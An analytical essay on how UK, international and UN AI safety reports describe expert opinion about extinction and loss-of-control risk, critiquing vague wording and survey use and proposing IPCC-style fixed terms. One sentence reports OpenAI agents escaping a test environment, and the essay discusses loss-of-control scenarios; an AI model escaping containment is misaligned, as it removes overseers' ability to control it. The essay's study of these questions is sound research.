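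The executive summary uses "highly unlikely" instead of "very low likelihood". The paper ends with the probability scale used by British intelligence analysts, in which "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and anything up to 5% is a "remote chance". Read on that scale, the summary means that many experts put the risk of human extinction or societal collapse at 10–20%, which is a substantial risk. The summary may use the phrase more loosely. But its claim can't be checked against any survey, because the wording could mean either 1% or 20% and the number of experts is not stated.

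On other subjects, the writers did report how opinion divided among the people they consulted. The "balance of opinion" was that open-source models would not catch up with the leading companies, and "most" thought that policy intervention would be necessary. The writers could have asked the same people about existential risk and published the result. The acknowledgements name 50 individuals, seven of them from Google DeepMind, so the result would have described a group chosen by officials and not the whole field. When the writers reported that the group's dates for artificial general intelligence ran from 2025 to never, they added that they did not claim to have a representative sample.

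The paper is an annex to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, whose introduction mentions "some experts who believe that some of these risks are overstated". These may be the annex's "many experts" or a different group, and neither phrase gives a number.

### Three groups without sizes

After the summit, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated advisers for an international assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its 75 contributors published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024.

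Its section on loss of control cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The contributors write that concern has grown partly because "a subset of researchers" now expect sufficiently advanced AI agents sooner than before. This sentence has three references, including the survey and a statement Bengio submitted to a US Senate forum. The text does not give the survey's figures, date, population or response rate.

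The survey doesn't quite show what the sentence claims either. AI Impacts compared the combined forecasts of two groups of respondents, and the group surveyed later expected high-level machine intelligence 13 years sooner. That change could have come from a few people giving much earlier dates or from many giving slightly earlier ones. The question also concerned machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, not AI agents.

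The contributors report that some experts think losing control of AI is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but so severe that it deserves attention. They don't estimate how many experts hold each view. They explain that there is little research on the risk and no agreed method for assessing it, so expert opinion can offer guidance but "cannot replace research".

The same contributors cite a survey much more fully in their section on jobs. They report that it covered 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven countries, and that around 80% of workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. The workers were describing their own experience, so their answers are easier to use than forecasts of extinction. But the figures also show that the report had room to state how many people a survey covered. Elsewhere in the section,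 the contributors call a dramatic fall in demand for labour a "relatively fringe" scenario among economists, without giving a count.

The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the following January, kept the three groups but changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in the last one. Readers can't tell whether experts had become more worried in eight months or only the wording had changed, and the section on loss of control contains no survey figures that would help.

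The contributors also changed how they described the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In 2024, they noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed it but that it did not explicitly mention loss of control. In 2025, they wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign. That is probably true of many signers, but the one-sentence statement doesn't show it.

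| Passage | Opinion described | Survey cited | What readers learn about the survey | What the passage is used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, on human-level AI | 50% chance by 2040–2068 | Several, from 2011 to 2022 | Years, general weaknesses and that answers varied | To show disagreement about timing |
| UK government, on existential risk | "Many experts" think it very unlikely | None | Not applicable | To suggest the size of a camp |
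| *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on timing | "A subset" expect advanced agents sooner | AI Impacts, 2023 | Only the reference | To show a change in opinion |
| *International AI Safety Report*, on loss of control | "Some" in each of three groups | None for the three groups | Not applicable | To show disagreement about risk |

None of these four passages uses a survey to say how great the danger is, which is the use that critics of the surveys fear most. But in avoiding that mistake, the writers also left out how large each camp is.

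They had a reasonable excuse for loss of control, because AI Impacts asked a different question. The 2025 report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It adds that this need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. AI Impacts asked how likely it is that people's inability to control AI will *cause* extinction or something similar. A researcher who thought loss of control almost certain but survivable could answer 0%, so the answers don't show how many people belong in each of the report's three groups.

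Disagreement among the contributors may also have encouraged vague wording, since people who disagree strongly can all accept a sentence that says "some" experts hold each view. The interim report's senior advisers included Dietterich, who declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey; Narayanan, who argues that such probabilities are too unreliable for policy; and Russell, who has long warned about the danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists all three again, along with Kapoor and Hinton.

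Bengio has described the survey differently outside the official reports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, cites it and the Center for AI Safety's statement for the claim that loss of control could be as severe as human extinction "according to a large number of AI researchers". The interim report had cited the same survey for a claim about "a subset", though that claim was about timing. Neither phrase is very informative, because a thousand people can be both a large number and a small subset.

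### The United Nations' poll and its scientific panel

The United Nations has also collected expert opinion itself. Its High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence commissioned an "AI Risk Global Pulse Check" for its 2024 final report, *Governing AI for humanity*. The UN describes the exercise as "the most comprehensive global horizon scanning exercise on AI risks to date". It published the responses in an annex, so readers don't have to rely on the selection in the main text.

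Horizon scanning is a search for problems that may be coming. Its organisers want people from many places and professions, because a narrow group might overlook a danger that others would notice. Horizon scanning does not aim to measure how common an opinion is, so even a comprehensive scan may not represent the opinions of AI experts.

The number of participants in the wider project could also be mistaken for the Pulse Check's sample size. More than 2,000 people took part in the Advisory Body's consultations, which included 18 expert discussions of particular issues and more than 50 sessions around the world. The body also received over 250 written submissions. An assessor who put "2,000 participants" beside one of the Pulse Check's percentages would make the poll look much larger than it was.

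The Advisory Body also proposed an international scientific panel on AI, which the UN has since set up. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the UN's announcement, the panel warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel can support such a claim with evidence about the systems and the safeguards, without surveying opinion.

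If the panel wants to say how many researchers fear extinction, it will need newer data, because AI Impacts' latest published survey answers date from December 2024 and will be more than two years old when the comprehensive report comes out. The panel's members come from every region, so they would also have to decide whether researchers who publish at six mainly international venues are the right people to count.

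### How the climate panel states agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports scientific agreement without polling scientists. Under guidance it adopted in 2010, chapter authors rate the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from very low to very high. Agreement means how consistently the literature supports the finding, so ninety papers by one laboratory would count for little if independent methods gave a different answer.

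When the evidence is good enough, the authors can also state a likelihood in words with fixed meanings. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 0–10%, for example, and "unlikely" means 0–33%. The guidance asks authors to leave a traceable account of how they reached their judgement, so that others can follow the reasoning. (The fixed meanings work only within one system. A 15% chance is "highly unlikely" to a British intelligence analyst but merely "unlikely" to the IPCC.)

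An AI assessment could use the same method. The 2025 report describes the evidence on loss of control as mixed and lists what is missing, such as further studies of current systems, analysis of which capabilities would be dangerous, and more realistic mathematical models. In the IPCC's terms, that looks like limited evidence and low agreement, so authors would have low confidence in any estimate of how likely loss of control is. Reporting this wouldn't require a survey, and it would be more informative than "some experts" because readers would learn that the disagreement persists for lack of evidence.

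Readers might mistake low confidence for low probability, though. The IPCC warns its authors that confidence is not a probability, and the distinction matters more when the outcome is extinction. Assessors could have very low confidence in every estimate of that risk even if its probability were 10%.

The IPCC's method also doesn't measure how many experts hold each view. This matters more for AI than for the cause of recent warming, on which specialists mostly agree. Authors who judge only the literature could leave out experts' opinions, but when they write that "some" experts think loss of control is likely, they are describing what people believe rather than the evidence.

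The IPCC's approach would work better for one sentence in the 2025 report, which states that "experts agree" that existing systems cannot create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. This implies that practically all experts hold that view, which no survey supports. The underlying claim is about what AI systems could do in January 2025, so the report could have based it only on tests of those systems. Its authors could then have updated that evidence when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment 18 months later.

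### A citation rewritten

The interim report's sentence about "a subset of researchers" would be more accurate if it read as follows:

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six AI venues, and 15% of those it reached took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey in 2022, the date was 2060. Asking the question in other ways moved the date by decades.

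This version is much longer, but each addition prevents a mistake. The description of the population stops readers from assuming it includes all AI researchers, and the last sentence stops them from treating 2047 as a settled expert view. I removed "subset" because the survey doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

The contributors could have used the same survey beside their three groups:

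In the same survey, 661 respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 51% answered 10% or more. A separate group, asked about the effects of AI advances in general, gave a median of 5%. These answers do not show how many researchers expect a loss of control that humanity would survive. Researchers who did not reply may hold different views.

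This supports a claim about how many people hold a view, but only among respondents and for one question. The second group's median is included because a reader who saw only the 10% might take it for the survey's main result. A longer assessment could also give the share of answers above 1% or 50%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes close to this standard in two sentences. They give the exact wording of the general extinction question, the number of answers, the median and the mean, but leave out the response rate and the share of respondents who answered above any cut-off, which an assessment would need to describe camps of opinion.

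The interim report had to cite the survey as a preprint. Grace and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, so later assessments can cite a peer-reviewed article. Peer review makes the survey easier to defend in a government document, but the views of the 85% of researchers who didn't respond are still unknown.

### Leaving the numbers out

The best argument against printing survey figures in an official report is that other people will quote them. A paragraph that gives a survey's date, response rate and two medians may be reduced to the headline "UN says half of AI experts fear extinction". The figure would then carry the authority of governments, although it came from the 15% of contacted authors who responded. Future respondents might also have seen the headline, and their answers would then partly reflect the report's influence.

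Some researchers told Scientific American that speculative polls are a poor way to judge how dangerous AI is. The interim report's contributors similarly wrote that opinion cannot replace research. That is a good reason not to present a survey's median estimate as the probability of disaster. But the contributors had already chosen to describe how opinion is divided, and a survey is research on that subject.

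A report that leaves out the figures still implies how large each group is. Suppose 9,998 of a field's 10,000 researchers think loss of control implausible, one thinks it likely and one sees a modest risk. If a report said that "some" researchers held each view, it would be accurate about the first group and only slightly inaccurate about the other two. Yet most readers would imagine three groups of broadly similar size, much as they would after hearing one expert from each side. A writer who uses "many", "a subset" or "relatively fringe" has estimated a share without stating it. If the estimate is wrong, as the one implied by the British paper's "many experts" may have been, nobody can correct it.

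If a report describes camps at all, this seems worse than citing a flawed survey and stating its flaws. But a short summary for ministers has no room for an 80-word citation. One solution is to give fixed meanings to the words for a camp's size, as the IPCC does with words for likelihood. For example, "some" could mean 10–30% of a stated population, "many" 30–50% and "most" more than half.

Wide ranges like these can still be accurate despite a fair amount of non-response bias. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If respondents were typical, "many" would describe either result. But if concerned researchers were more than 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others, the true share behind the 38% would be below 30%, and "many" would be too strong. The true share would be below 10% only if concerned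 researchers were more than 5.5 times as likely to answer. At a 15% response rate, that means about 57% of them replied and only 10% of everyone else did.

That is hard to believe, because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". A one-line summary could therefore state that in 2023, more than a tenth of recent authors at six leading AI venues probably saw at least a 10% risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction. This is a much smaller claim than "half of AI researchers", but unlike "some experts", it specifies a population, a date and a minimum share.
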